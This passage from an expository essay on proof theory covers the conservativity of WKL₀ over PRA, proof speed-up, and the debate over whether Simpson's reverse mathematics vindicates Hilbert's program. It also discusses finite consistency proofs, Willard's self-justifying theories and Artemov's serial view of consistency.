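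Friedman's conjecture so far has good support in classical number theory and combinatorics, but for theorems like Fermat's Last Theorem, no one has proved even the much weaker claim that PA suffices.

### Larger bases for theorems that fail the test

A theorem that cannot be reduced to PRA may still be reducible to a stronger theory. The Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, the Ascoli lemma and the existence of maximal ideals are provable in ACA₀, which proves exactly the same sentences about numbers as PA. Anyone who accepts PA can therefore accept every numerical consequence of these theorems without believing in infinite sets.

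Feferman took this further with a system named W after Weyl, which has variables for many types of mathematical object and so needs less coding than ACA₀. Like ACA₀, W is conservative over PA. Kohlenbach recounts that the power of W led Feferman to propose that all, or almost all, of the mathematics used in science can be developed in it. If Feferman is right, scientists do not need to rely on more than the arithmetic of whole numbers, even when they use theorems that fail Simpson's test.

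The perfect set theorem for closed sets needs ATR₀, which is much stronger than PA but can be reduced to predicative mathematics. Predicativists accept the natural numbers as a completed whole, but they accept a set of numbers only if its definition refers to no sets except those already defined.

In the 1960s, Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently determined how far building sets in such stages can go. ATR₀ itself is not predicative, because its axiom applies to every well-ordering, and the definition of a well-ordering refers to all sets of numbers. But Friedman, Kenneth McAloon and Simpson proved that ATR₀ is conservative over one of Feferman's predicative systems for Π¹₁ sentences. Each Π¹₁ consequence of the perfect set theorem therefore has a predicative proof, much as each Π⁰₂ consequence of the Heine–Borel theorem has a finitary one.

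This method does not extend to the Cantor–Bendixson theorem, which requires Π¹₁-CA₀. That system proves the consistency of ATR₀, a Π⁰₁ sentence that predicative methods cannot prove.

### Two rates of growth

A conservation theorem guarantees that a proof exists in the weaker theory, but that proof may be much longer. Logicians measure a proof's size by the number of symbols in it. In *Ramsey's theorem for pairs, collection, and proof size* (2020), Kołodziejczyk, Wong and Yokoyama observe that the prominent cases usually follow one of two patterns. Either a proof of size n in the stronger theory has a counterpart in the weaker theory whose size is at most a polynomial in n, such as n³, or the increase can be as large as a stack of exponentials whose height depends on n. The following table compares these rates.

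| n | n³ | 2ⁿ | Stack of n twos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 64 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 125 | 32 | a number with 19,729 digits |
| 6 | 216 | 64 | a number whose digits are so many that it takes 19,728 digits to write how many |

One theory has non-elementary speed-up over another if no stack of exponentials of fixed height bounds the increase in proof length. IΣ₁, the theory of numbers with Σ⁰₁ induction, has such a speed-up over PRA. Aleksandar Ignjatović showed in his thesis, *Fragments of First and Second-Order Arithmetic and Length of Proofs* (1990), that this happens even for equations without variables, each of which a single calculation can verify. He published the result with Patrick Caldon in 2005. According to the article's abstract, which Zach reproduces in *Caldon and Ignjatović on Mathematical Instrumentalism*, the powerful principles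 studied in reverse mathematics shorten the proofs of IΣ₁ by only a polynomial factor. By contrast, ACA₀, which is conservative over PA rather than IΣ₁, has non-elementary speed-up over PA.

Weak König's lemma is among the principles that can be eliminated from proofs without making them much longer. Kowalik (2025), in *A non-speedup result for the chain-antichain principle over a weak base theory*, credits Avigad with the method that shows this for WKL₀ over RCA₀. Avigad's method turns Harrington's forcing into a translation between formal proofs. It replaces each statement about the path that forcing adds with a statement in the language of RCA₀ about which infinite trees guarantee it. Each line of a proof in WKL₀ then becomes a short piece of a proof in RCA₀.

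Kołodziejczyk and colleagues proved the same for Ramsey's theorem for pairs and two colours. A polynomial-time algorithm turns any proof of a Π⁰₃ sentence in WKL₀ plus that theorem into a proof in RCA₀, and then into one in IΣ₁. They note that a large speed-up would have suggested that the conservation theorem had little practical relevance.

### How quantifiers shorten a proof

The Ackermann function π makes it possible to see why IΣ₁ can have much shorter proofs than PRA. Let J(i) be the statement that row i of the function always has a value, meaning that for every x there is a z with π(i, x) = z. IΣ₁ proves J(0), and by Σ⁰₁ induction on x it proves that J(i) implies J(i + 1). It cannot prove J(i) for all i at once. One can prove J(65,536) by applying the implication 65,536 times, but there is a shorter way:

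1. Let J₁(x) be the statement that, for every y, J(y) implies J(y + 2ˣ). We already have J₁(0), since 2⁰ = 1. J₁(x) implies J₁(x + 1), because adding 2ˣ twice is the same as adding 2ˣ⁺¹.
2. Define J₂ from J₁ in the same way, and then J₃, J₄ and J₅. The same argument shows that each of these statements holds for 0, and for x + 1 whenever it holds for x.
3. J₅(0) allows a step of 1 in J₄, so J₄(1) follows from J₄(0). J₄(1) allows a step of 2 in J₃, which gives J₃(2). Continuing in this way gives J₂(4), J₁(16) and finally J(65,536).

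With one more level, we would reach row 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Each new level adds relatively little to the proof, even though the formulas become longer.

PRA has no quantifiers and cannot express J₁. A PRA proof that row 65,536 always has a value must include the definition of a primitive recursive function that computes the row. Each step in the function's definition raises the row of π that bounds the function by only a small fixed amount, so the definition alone takes tens of thousands of steps. For row 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, it would take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

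### A weaker base theory

How much Ramsey's theorem shortens proofs depends on the theory to which one reduces it. Friedman's conjecture suggests EFA as a standard, and the corresponding base theory is RCA₀*, which Simpson and Rick Smith introduced in 1986. RCA₀* replaces the Σ⁰₁ induction of RCA₀ with induction for properties that a bounded search can decide, and adds the axiom that exponentiation always has a value. It proves the same Π⁰₂ sentences as EFA. Adding Ramsey's theorem for pairs to RCA₀* produces no new Π⁰₃ theorems, but Kołodziejczyk and colleagues showed that it gives non-elementary speed-up, even for sentences that assert only that a number with some checkable property exists.

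The difference arises because RCA₀* does not prove that every set with arbitrarily large members contains k elements for every number k. We call k safe if every such unbounded set contains k elements. Suppose that k is safe but 2^(k/2) is not. Then some unbounded set A has fewer than 2^(k/2) elements. By a classical result, we can colour the pairs from A red and blue so that no k elements form a homogeneous set. But Ramsey's theorem gives an unbounded homogeneous subset of A, which contains k elements because k is safe. This is a contradiction, so with Ramsey's theorem, 2^(k/2) is safe whenever k is. Kołodziejczyk and colleagues derive the speed-up from this exponential increase.

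By contrast, Kowalik proved that a related theorem about partial orders, the chain–antichain principle, shortens proofs in RCA₀* by at most a polynomial factor. The principle states that every partial order on the natural numbers has an infinite set whose elements are either all comparable with one another or all incomparable. In the finite version, k(k − 1) elements are enough to guarantee k that are all comparable or all incomparable. Because k(k − 1) is a polynomial in k, the argument above yields no exponential increase.

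Kołodziejczyk and Sun (2026), in *The cohesive and stable Ramsey theorems and proof size*, settled the question of proof size for the two parts into which Cholak, Jockusch and Slaman had split Ramsey's theorem for pairs. The first part, which finds an infinite set on which each number has a limiting colour, already has non-elementary speed-up over RCA₀*. The second part, which finds a homogeneous set once the limiting colours exist, shortens proofs of Π⁰₃ sentences only polynomially.

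### Eliminating infinite methods in practice

Someone who wants to avoid infinite sets but accepts reasoning with quantifiers over numbers can thus translate proofs from WKL₀ into IΣ₁ with a moderate increase in length. Proofs become much longer when one also removes the quantifiers to obtain a proof in PRA, which is what a strict finitist needs. PRA proves that Sieg's translation works, so a finitist can know that a PRA proof exists without writing it out. But concluding from this that the theorem is true requires the reflection principle for PRA, which PRA does not prove.

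Non-elementary speed-up describes the worst cases, and most mathematicians do not study the rows of the Ackermann function. Dirichlet's theorem has a proof in EFA that people found by hand. Avigad also warns that the length of a formal proof is a crude measure of how much a theorem needs infinite methods. Even a proof in elementary arithmetic may encode ideas from analysis that a reader needs in order to understand it.

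Mathematicians who want numerical information from a proof face a related difficulty because, as Kohlenbach remarks, a bound known only to be primitive recursive is usually much too large to be useful. He therefore works with systems weaker than PRA. He also treats lemmas of certain logical forms as axioms and analyses only the rest of the argument, since these lemmas do not affect the growth of the bounds, however non-constructive their proofs are.

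## Whether the reduction vindicates Hilbert

At the 1985 symposium, Nick Goodman asked why anyone should continue a program that Gödel had shown to be impossible, when they could appeal to direct intuition about the universe of sets. In *Answers to Some Possible Objections*, Simpson replied that it was too early to declare the program dead, because Gödel's theorem rules out only complete success. He called the results on WKL₀ "a remarkable vindication of Hilbert" and "an embarrassing defeat" for those who had taken Gödel's theorem as the end of finitistic reductionism.

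Nobody disputes the conservation theorem or the list of theorems provable in WKL₀. Whether they vindicate Hilbert depends on what he wanted and on what someone who doubts the infinite can learn from them.

### What Simpson wanted to defend

Simpson was answering not finitists but writers such as Morris Kline, who held that "there is no truth in mathematics", and the physicist Eugene Wigner, who saw no rational explanation for the usefulness of mathematics in physics. Simpson held that the only way to show that mathematics is valid is to show that it refers to reality. He thought that finitary formulas do so in a common-sense way, because they describe discrete or repeating processes, such as counting sheep or days, but that infinite sets do not obviously correspond to anything.

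He conceded that the reduction makes nobody more confident that a proof in WKL₀ is formally correct. He thought it was valuable because it shows that any finitary statement proved in WKL₀ is true in the real world. He rejected Goodman's suggestion on similar grounds, arguing that only the first few levels of the set-theoretic universe resemble anything outside the mind.

This is more convincing for small numbers than for large ones. PRA also proves statements about towers of exponentials so large that no known physical process has that many steps. Simpson dismissed the ultrafinitists, who set a bound on the natural numbers, because they had neither refuted finitary mathematics nor shown what their own textbooks would look like. That is a fair reason to keep using PRA, but it does not show that everything PRA proves is about the physical world.

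### Is it still Hilbert's program?

Sieg, whose procedure for translating proofs Simpson relies on, objected in 1990 that Simpson had misread Hilbert. According to Eastaugh (2018), in *Computational reverse mathematics and foundational analysis*, Sieg suggested that the project might be better understood as a partial realization of the views of Leopold Kronecker, a nineteenth-century mathematician who rejected infinitary reasoning. The suggestion has some force, because Hilbert wanted to keep all of mathematics, and a method for sorting theorems by whether they meet a finitary standard seems closer to what Kronecker would have needed.

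But the two men may have had the same standard in mind. In *On the outside looking in* (2010), Burgess wrote that although Brouwer provoked Hilbert's program, its real target was Kronecker's finitism, which had inspired objections to Hilbert's early basis theorem. On this account, Hilbert wanted to convince a finitist that classical mathematics is valuable for proving statements the finitist already understands. Simpson's results at least address that question.

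Simpson admitted that deducing axioms from theorems has no place in Hilbert's description of the program. His explanation was that Hilbert expected to reduce everything and so had no reason to find out which parts are reducible. He thought Hilbert "would have recognized something of his own intention" in the work.

A larger departure from Hilbert comes in the third task, the finitary consistency proof. PRA proves only that WKL₀ is consistent if PRA is, because an outright proof would also establish the consistency of PRA. Simpson therefore accepted a relative consistency proof where Hilbert had wanted an outright one. The phrase "partial realization" suggests only his other concession, which was to settle for part of mathematics.

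Detlefsen objects to the conservativity requirement itself, because he reads Hilbert as needing only an assurance that infinitary mathematics never conflicts with finitary mathematics. He also thinks that only the useful part of infinitary mathematics needs a justification. An infinitary proof has no advantage if it is more complex than a finitary proof of the same theorem, and it plays no role in actual reasoning if it is too long for people to follow. Detlefsen calls what remains after excluding such proofs the "Hilbertian residue".

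By this standard, Simpson asks for too much when he demands conservativity, and he demands it of a system that contains many proofs nobody would ever use. But the residue is hard to study because it changes with what people know. An analytic proof of a theorem about primes would leave the residue once someone found a simpler finitary proof. Logicians can prove theorems about WKL₀, by contrast, because its axioms are fixed.

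### One theorem at a time

Hilbert hoped to justify infinitary mathematics once and for all. Simpson's critics could say that his approach is only piecemeal, since someone must re-prove each theorem in WKL₀ or a similar system before it counts as reducible. Simpson answered with the reasoning behind his 85 percent estimate, that whole branches of mathematics can be developed in such a system once a few key existence theorems are proved there. He admitted that his "plodding procedure" was less sweeping than Hilbert's plan, and he challenged anyone to find a better one. He wrote that a wholesale reduction of some large, easily identified part of mathematics would be desirable, but that nobody knew whether it was possible.

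In one sense the reduction of WKL₀ is already wholesale, because a single theorem covers every proof in the system. The piecemeal work is finding out which theorems the system can prove. Some of that work is unavoidable, as we know from Ramsey's theorem for pairs. The work will probably never end, since by Towsner's theorem no system of this kind is the final one.

A related complaint is that WKL₀ and its extension WKL₀⁺ are *ad hoc*, since no philosopher would arrive at either system from first principles. Simpson replied that their axioms express compactness and Baire category, which are found throughout analysis and guarantee in different ways that a continuous space has "enough points". He added that mathematicians may choose principles to suit their needs, as long as those principles are compatible with the other sciences and sound philosophy.

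Eastaugh accepts that WKL₀ is a natural place to stop, because so many theorems are equivalent to its main axiom. But a finitist who accepts the reduction has no reason to stop there, since it also holds for WKL₀⁺ and for WKL₀ with Ramsey's theorem for pairs. The systems that mathematicians find natural are therefore not exactly the ones that finitism justifies. This does little to weaken Simpson's position, since he never claimed that WKL₀ was the only realization of Hilbert's program.

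### Feferman's relativized program

On the same panel, Feferman described his reductions to predicative mathematics as a "relativized" form of Hilbert's program. Sieg, opening the symposium, had likewise interpreted Bernays as calling for a generalized form of the program. Simpson regarded all such work as belonging to different programs, and wrote that Feferman's predicativism and Gentzen's infinite ordinals could "by no stretch of the imagination" be viewed as finitistic.

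Simpson's and Feferman's positions were closer than this suggests. In his article from the symposium, *Hilbert's program relativized; Proof-theoretical and foundational reductions* (1988), Feferman described his aims as "going beyond those advanced by Hilbert", and he did not claim that predicative reasoning is finitary. For him, a reduction of a theory T₁ to a theory T₂ consists of a computable function that turns T₁ proofs of certain sentences into T₂ proofs of the same sentences, together with a proof in T₂ that the function does so. In practice, PRA is usually enough to prove this. So even when T₂ goes well beyond finitism, Hilbert could have accepted the argument connecting the two theories. Simpson's reduction is the case in which T₂ is PRA.

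Simpson and Feferman differed over what a reduction is for. Simpson wanted to connect infinitary mathematics with physical reality, and he saw no use in reducing it to a theory that critics could also dismiss as a mental game. Feferman wanted to know which assumptions depend on which others. One result was his answer to the argument that we must believe in set theory because science cannot do without it. If his system W is enough for science, scientific practice gives us very little evidence about which infinite sets exist.

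Gentzen and his successors gave up the finitary standard, while Simpson gave up part of the mathematics and the outright consistency proof. It is hard to see why only one of these approaches should count as continuing Hilbert's program, although Simpson has a good case that finitism mattered more to Hilbert than his other requirements.

### Burgess's objection

Burgess (1999), in *Review of Subsystems of Second Order Arithmetic*, considered whether the conservation theorem in Simpson's textbook partially realizes Hilbert's program, and answered "not yet". His reservation, mild at first, was that the textbook proves the theorem with infinite models. Offering such a proof to a finitist, he wrote, is rather like telling an atheist to accept a doctrine because the pope has proclaimed it and has also proclaimed that his doctrinal pronouncements are infallible. Burgess would change his answer to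 yes once there was a finitary proof of the theorem, or even a finitary proof that one must exist. Friedman had recently posted such a proof, and Sieg's procedure was already fourteen years old.

By 2010 Burgess had found a difficulty that a finitary proof of conservation does not remove. Eastaugh states it formally in the 2026 overview. Let φ be any Π⁰₁ sentence.

| Statement | Does PRA prove it? |
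|---|---|
| If WKL₀ proves φ, then PRA proves φ | Yes, for every φ |
| If PRA proves φ, then φ | Only if PRA already proves φ |
| If WKL₀ proves φ, then φ | Only if PRA already proves φ |

The first row is the conservation theorem. The finitist wants the statement in the last row, which would make WKL₀ a trustworthy source of finitary truths. Deriving the last row from the first requires the middle row, the reflection principle for PRA.

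By Löb's theorem, PRA proves the statement "if PRA proves φ, then φ" only when it already proves φ, and then the statement is not needed. PRA does not prove the instance for 0 = 1, which amounts to the consistency of PRA.

Tait argued that everything provable in PRA is finitistically provable, but he also pointed out that this claim is made from outside finitism, because it refers to all primitive recursive functions and the finitist has no concept of an arbitrary function on the numbers. To the finitist, "PRA proves φ" means only that some string of symbols obeys certain rules and ends in φ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burgess concluded that the finitist can understand Sieg's procedure only as a way of turning proofs in one formal system into proofs in another, not into finitary arguments.

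### A finitist checks a proof

Simpson was fairly confident that one could write out an analytic proof of Dirichlet's theorem in WKL₀. Sieg's procedure would turn such a proof into a PRA proof about a particular primitive recursive function f. The PRA proof would establish that if a and d have no common factor, then f(a, d, x) is a prime greater than x in the sequence a, a + d, a + 2d, …. For example, f(3, 4, 10) might be 11.

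The finitist has no opinion about p, which mentions infinite sets, but can examine q as follows:

1. Only finitely many functions appear in q. For each one, the finitist confirms that its equations give a value at 0 and a rule for getting from n to n + 1, using functions already checked.
2. The remaining lines follow from earlier ones by logic, substitution or induction. Where q uses induction to prove A(x), the finitist sees how to verify any given instance. To reach A(3), for example, one starts from A(0) and applies the induction step three times.
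3. Having checked every line, the finitist accepts the last one and therefore Dirichlet's theorem.

The finitist now knows the theorem from the proof q alone. WKL₀ and Sieg's procedure only helped to find q.

Another proof in WKL₀ leads to another output, which may contain new functions, so the finitist has to start checking again. Checking all outputs at once would require knowing that every primitive recursive definition determines a value for every input. The natural way to show this is to describe a single method that computes all the functions of PRA, but no such method is primitive recursive. List the primitive recursive functions of one variable as f₀, f₁, f₂, …, and let e(k, n) be the value of fₖ at n. If e were primitive recursive, then e(n, n) + 1 would be too, so it would be some fₖ on the list. At n = k this gives fₖ(k) = fₖ(k) + 1, which is impossible.

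So the finitist can accept each output of the procedure after checking it, but cannot assert that all outputs are true. Similarly, RCA₀ proves that each particular row of the Ackermann function is total, but not that all rows are.

The length of the proofs makes the objection more serious in practice. Removing quantifiers can lengthen a proof so much that no one could write it down. A finitist with a short proof in WKL₀ would then know that a PRA proof exists but could not inspect it. A general guarantee would be most useful in these cases.

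### Possible replies

One reply is that nobody should have wanted more assurance than the line-by-line check. A contributor to the mailing list on the foundations of mathematics wrote in *conservative extensions* that conservativity lets one treat the additional axioms as mere instruments, "harmlessly introduced" to make proofs easier. This seems right for any proof short enough to translate, because the finitist can check the finitary proof and never has to trust WKL₀. But Hilbert promised an instrument whose results would not need checking each time. He expected a consistency proof to settle in advance that they would be correct.

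Using stronger axioms may still improve understanding. Burgess makes this point about the corresponding program for predicative mathematics, in which Simpson proposed to use ATR₀ as an instrument. The same objection applies there, because the predicativist cannot understand the analysis by which logicians determined the limits of predicative proof, and must check that each translated proof is acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burgess concludes that the advantage lies in the concepts the stronger axioms let one reason with, not in any shortcut to a predicative proof. A finitist might say the same about contour integration, which led mathematicians to theorems about primes that they might not otherwise have found.

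Another defence of the reduction relies on Kreisel's account of finitism, in which a finitary proof that every instance of A(x) is provable in an accepted system entitles the finitist to assert A(x). Detlefsen has defended a similar but restricted rule, which lets one infer a general statement from its instances, though Aleksandar Ignjatović has criticized it. Tait replied to Kreisel that the finitist can accept each primitive recursive definition but not primitive recursion in general. If Kreisel is right, finitary reasoning extends to PA, which proves the reflection principle for PRA, and the reduction of WKL₀ succeeds completely. But to use this defence, Simpson would have to give up Tait's thesis, and with it his own claim that the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem is irreducible.

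Burgess offers a way out that leaves Tait's thesis alone, which is to start from a weaker infinitary system. Let WKL₀\* be RCA₀\*, the base theory with exponentiation and less induction, together with weak König's lemma. This system is conservative over EFA for Π⁰₁ sentences, and Eastaugh notes that Sieg gave a finitary proof of this in 1991. PRA also proves that EFA is consistent, and by Hilbert's argument about Fermat's theorem it follows that every Π⁰₁ sentence provable in EFA is true. The three statements now become:

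- If WKL₀\* proves φ, then EFA proves φ.
- If EFA proves φ, then φ.
- If WKL₀\* proves φ, then φ.

PRA proves all three for every Π⁰₁ sentence φ. A finitist can therefore trust a Π⁰₁ theorem of WKL₀\* without translating its proof. PRA also proves that WKL₀\* is consistent, which is what Hilbert originally asked for. The gap in Simpson's argument arises because he reduced WKL₀ to PRA, which is the strongest theory the finitist has, so the finitist has no stronger theory in which to justify PRA.

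Eastaugh reports that WKL₀\* proves many, though not all, of the ordinary theorems provable in WKL₀. But if Friedman's conjecture about EFA is correct, published theorems about finite objects can be proved without the induction that WKL₀\* lacks, and a finitist interested only in such theorems might lose very little by working in WKL₀\*.

Simpson could answer that he never set out to persuade a strict finitist. He considered finitary mathematics to be "as firmly grounded as a science can be". Someone who agrees can accept the reflection principle for PRA without asking PRA to prove it, and can then trust every Π⁰₁ theorem of WKL₀. Most people who find the reduction impressive probably hold this position. But their grounds for trusting PRA also lead them to accept that PRA is consistent, a finitary statement that PRA does not prove. They therefore need some reason to treat PRA as the limit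 of what is secure.

### What each side must concede

Eastaugh has described the reduction more cautiously over time. The 2018 paper concluded that Simpson's finitistic reductionism should be taken seriously as a foundation for mathematics, but left open whether PRA captures finitism. In the 2024 encyclopedia entry, Eastaugh presented Burgess's argument as the most incisive objection and did not resolve it. According to the 2026 overview, finitists can know that an individual proof in WKL₀ establishes a finitary truth, but not that WKL₀ as a whole proves only finitary truths.

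That division seems right, and it requires both sides to concede something. Simpson's defenders have to accept that for WKL₀ the finitist gets a method for replacing proofs and a consistency proof conditional on PRA. Hilbert wanted a finitary argument that would make further checking unnecessary, and PRA cannot provide one for the largest reducible systems. "Vindication" is too strong for WKL₀, though it fits the smaller system WKL₀\* rather well.

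Every finitary theorem with a proof in WKL₀ also has a proof that uses no infinite sets, and a finitary procedure produces that proof. This result holds despite Burgess's objection, and it shows that Gödel's theorem did not make Hilbert's program worthless. Sieg may be right that this is not the program Hilbert described, but before 1976 nobody had shown that so much of analysis and algebra could meet Hilbert's finitary standard even in this limited way.

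## What a theory can still prove about its own consistency

PRA proves that WKL₀* is consistent, but WKL₀* cannot prove this itself. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent theory T with enough arithmetic does not prove Con(T), the sentence "for every x, x does not code a T-proof of 0 = 1". T can still prove weaker statements about its own consistency, and the theorem does not apply to some theories with very little arithmetic.

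### Consistency up to a given length

Let Con(T, n) be the statement that no T-proof of 0 = 1 has n symbols or fewer. Only finitely many strings are that short, so a consistent T can prove Con(T, n) by checking that none of them is a proof of 0 = 1. The number of strings grows exponentially with n, and so does the length of a proof that checks each one. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, such a proof of Con(T, 100) would have to check about 10¹³⁰ strings.

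In 1979 Friedman asked whether T has proofs of Con(T, n) whose length is at most a polynomial in n. Pavel Pudlák showed that PA, the standard axioms of set theory and many finitely axiomatized theories do. T can define truth for formulas of limited complexity, although no theory of this kind can define it for all formulas of its own language. A limited definition is enough because a proof with n symbols cannot contain a formula with more than n symbols, and the length of the definition needed is polynomial in n. T can then prove that the axioms are true in this sense and that the rules of inference preserve truth. Every line of a proof with at most n symbols is therefore true, and since 0 = 1 is false, this rules out all proofs of 0 = 1 up to that length at once. If the polynomial were n³, a proof of a million symbols would cover all proofs of up to 100 symbols.

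Friedman also proved that the length must be at least nᵋ for some fixed ε > 0. Pudlák (2016) explains in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* that the proof adapts Gödel's argument, using a sentence D that means that D itself has no T-proof of n symbols or fewer.

1. Suppose D had such a proof. Checking the proof would refute D, so T would prove both D and its negation. The resulting contradiction would take at most m symbols, where m is a polynomial in n.
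2. T can formalize this reasoning briefly, so it has a short derivation of D from Con(T, m).
3. T is consistent, so D has no proof of n symbols or fewer. Any proof of Con(T, m) must therefore have nearly n symbols itself.

If m = n³, a proof of Con(T, m) has length at least roughly the cube root of m, so ε is about ⅓.

*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out that this lower bound implies Gödel's second theorem. If T proved Con(T), it could prove each Con(T, n) by substituting a numeral for a variable. A binary numeral for n has about log n symbols, so these proofs would grow only logarithmically and would eventually be shorter than nᵋ, contradicting the bound.

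For some theories and a convenient format for proofs, Pudlák brought the upper and lower bounds close together, to within constant factors of n and n/(log n)² respectively. These bounds describe rates of growth, whereas Friedman had wanted actual numbers for systems close to mathematical practice. In *Goedel's Second* he called the state of that question "rather unclear".

### Certifying a stronger theory

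A T-proof of Con(T, n) gives little reassurance to someone who doubts T, since an inconsistent T would prove it too. A proof in a weaker theory would be more reassuring. Krajíček and Pudlák (1989) wrote in *Propositional Proof Systems, the Consistency of First Order Theories* that it would be "extremely interesting" for the foundations of mathematics to know how hard such proofs are to find.

Let S⁺ be the theory S together with the axiom Con(S), and let Con(S⁺, n) say that S⁺ has no proof of a contradiction of length at most n. If S⁺ is consistent, S proves Con(S⁺, n) for each n, because it can check every string up to that length. Pudlák conjectured that S has no proofs of these statements whose length is polynomial in n. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers what similar conjectures would mean for a sceptic who accepts only some theory much weaker than PA. If they are true,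 any proof we could show the sceptic would rule out only contradictions in PA that are much shorter than the proof itself, so the sceptic might see no reason to stop looking for longer contradictions.

*Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (2026) still treats Pudlák's conjecture as open. Proving it would also prove the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Con(T, n) states that a search among strings of n symbols will fail, so if P equalled NP, a single theory S would have polynomial-length proofs of all true statements of this form, for every theory T. S would then be a counterexample to Pudlák's conjecture. *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) gives another consequence of Pudlák's conjecture, that propositional logic has no optimal proof system, meaning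 one whose proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of every other system.

It matters that S⁺ proves the consistency of S. Pavel Hrubeš found that many theories S have polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of S plus some true sentence that S does not prove. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) gives a more natural example, in which the added sentence is a weakened form of Con(PA) that PA still does not prove.

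### Consistency of finite parts

PA has infinitely many axioms, because it has an induction axiom for every formula. Let Fₙ be the theory consisting of the first n axioms of PA. Andrzej Mostowski showed that, for each n, PA proves Con(Fₙ). Con(Fₙ) covers proofs of any length from those n axioms.

The proof again uses a truth definition. A proof in Fₙ may contain lemmas far more complicated than the axioms, but PA can show that cut elimination removes them. The remaining formulas have limited complexity, so one truth definition covers them all, and the argument used for bounded lengths works here too. Mostowski's theorem implies that no finite set of axioms is equivalent to PA, since PA would then prove its own consistency.

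However, PA does not prove the single sentence "for every n, Con(Fₙ)". Any PA-proof of 0 = 1 would use only finitely many axioms and would therefore be a proof in some Fₙ. PA can prove this fact, so if it also proved the general sentence, it would prove Con(PA).

The proofs for individual n do not combine into one because a larger n may require truth definitions for more complicated formulas. A single proof can use only finitely many such definitions, and by Alfred Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all of arithmetic. Richard Kimberly Heck observes in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019) that PA does prove "for every n, PA proves that IΣₙ is consistent", where IΣₙ is PA with induction restricted to Σ⁰ₙ formulas. Concluding from this within PA that IΣₙ is consistent for every n would require a reflection principle for PA, just as Burgess's finitist needed one for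 PRA.

We can see the failure in a nonstandard model of the kind Grobner (2026) describes in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), some model of PA contains a number that codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1. Con(Fₙ) is still true in this model for every ordinary n, because PA proves it. The supposed proof must therefore use an axiom whose place in the list is a nonstandard number, so the general sentence is false in the model.

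### Theories that prove their own consistency

From 1993 the computer scientist Dan Willard looked for theories weak enough to prove their own consistency. He added an axiom that refers to itself: "There is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this sentence." Gödel's methods make it possible to write such an axiom, and the theory then proves its own consistency in one line. But the axiom itself can introduce a contradiction. Adding it to PA does so immediately, by Gödel's second theorem. Willard's main task was to find theories that remain consistent when the axiom is added.

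In *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems*, Willard (2013) traces the danger to how quickly a theory can reach large numbers. Starting from 2, doubling n times gives 2ⁿ⁺¹, while squaring n times gives 2 to the power 2ⁿ. After 100 steps, the first number has 102 binary digits and the second has more than 10³⁰. The faster growth lets the theory carry out Gödel's self-referential argument about its own proofs.

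Many of Willard's theories therefore do not prove that multiplication is total, meaning that any two numbers have a product. They express multiplication as the relation "x times y is z", which one can define using division. They can still prove that if x times y is z, then y times x is z.

Whether a theory can prove its own consistency also depends on the form of proof permitted. Ordinary proofs can use lemmas. The method of semantic tableaux does without them: one assumes that a statement is false and breaks the assumption into simpler parts until every case is contradictory. The two methods prove the same theorems, but eliminating lemmas can make a proof longer by a tower of exponentials. A theory that cannot prove that such large numbers exist may therefore be able to prove that no tableau proof ends in 0 = 1, but not that no ordinary proof does.

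| Operations the theory proves total | Form of proof | Can it prove its own consistency? |
|---|---|---|
| None, not even adding 1 | Ordinary | Yes, for some theories |
| Adding 1 | Ordinary | No, for all natural theories |
| Addition | Tableaux | Yes, for some theories |
| Addition and multiplication | Tableaux | No, for most theories |

The second row comes from work by Pudlák and Robert Solovay, which Willard reviews in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (2018). The limit between the second and third rows is sharp. Theories with total addition can still prove their own consistency if tableau proofs may use Π₁ or Σ₁ sentences as lemmas, but not if the lemmas may have one more alternation of quantifiers.

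A theory without total multiplication loses mainly theorems that large numbers exist. It does not prove that every number has a square, and it cannot use Euclid's construction of a new prime from x! + 1. Willard can still include every Π₁ theorem of PA, rewritten with multiplication as a relation. In theories with total addition, these theorems include a version of Euclid's theorem, which states that for every positive x there is a prime greater than x and at most 2x. The bound 2x makes this statement Π₁.

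Willard concedes that his theories have no short proofs that numbers as large as 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ exist, but argues that engineers rarely need them. His theories can prove that multiplication with rounding is total, and that an operation returning the two halves of a product separately is also total. This defence is reasonable for some computing applications, but it does not help Hilbert's program much, since ordinary finitary arithmetic includes multiplication. The evidence for consistency comes from Willard's proof that adding the self-referential axiom is safe, not from the axiom itself. That proof assumes that the original axioms are true.

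### Consistency as a series of statements

The logician Sergei Artemov keeps all of PA but disputes that Con(PA) is the right way to express its consistency. According to Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, Hilbert treated consistency as an infinite series of statements, one for each formal proof D, that D does not end in a contradiction. A proof of such a series has two parts. One is a selector, a primitive recursive function s that produces a PA-proof of each statement, and the other is a PA-proof that s always succeeds. Artemov constructs a selector for which PA proves:

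For every x, s(x) codes a PA-proof that x does not code a PA-proof of 0 = 1.

Given a proof D, the selector measures the complexity of its formulas and chooses a truth definition that covers them. It then constructs a PA-proof that every line of D is true and that 0 = 1 is not. Each D can have its own truth definition, so the selector does not need one that works for all formulas. Gödel's theorem does not rule out this construction, because the displayed sentence is not Con(PA).

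Artemov argues that mathematicians already accept such proofs. For example, textbooks prove a principle of induction "for every formula" by explaining how to construct a proof for any given formula. He also objects that in some models the quantifier in Con(PA) ranges over nonstandard numbers, which do not code real proofs. Artemov (2026) concludes in *Provability of Consistency* that the common claim that PA cannot prove its own consistency is false.

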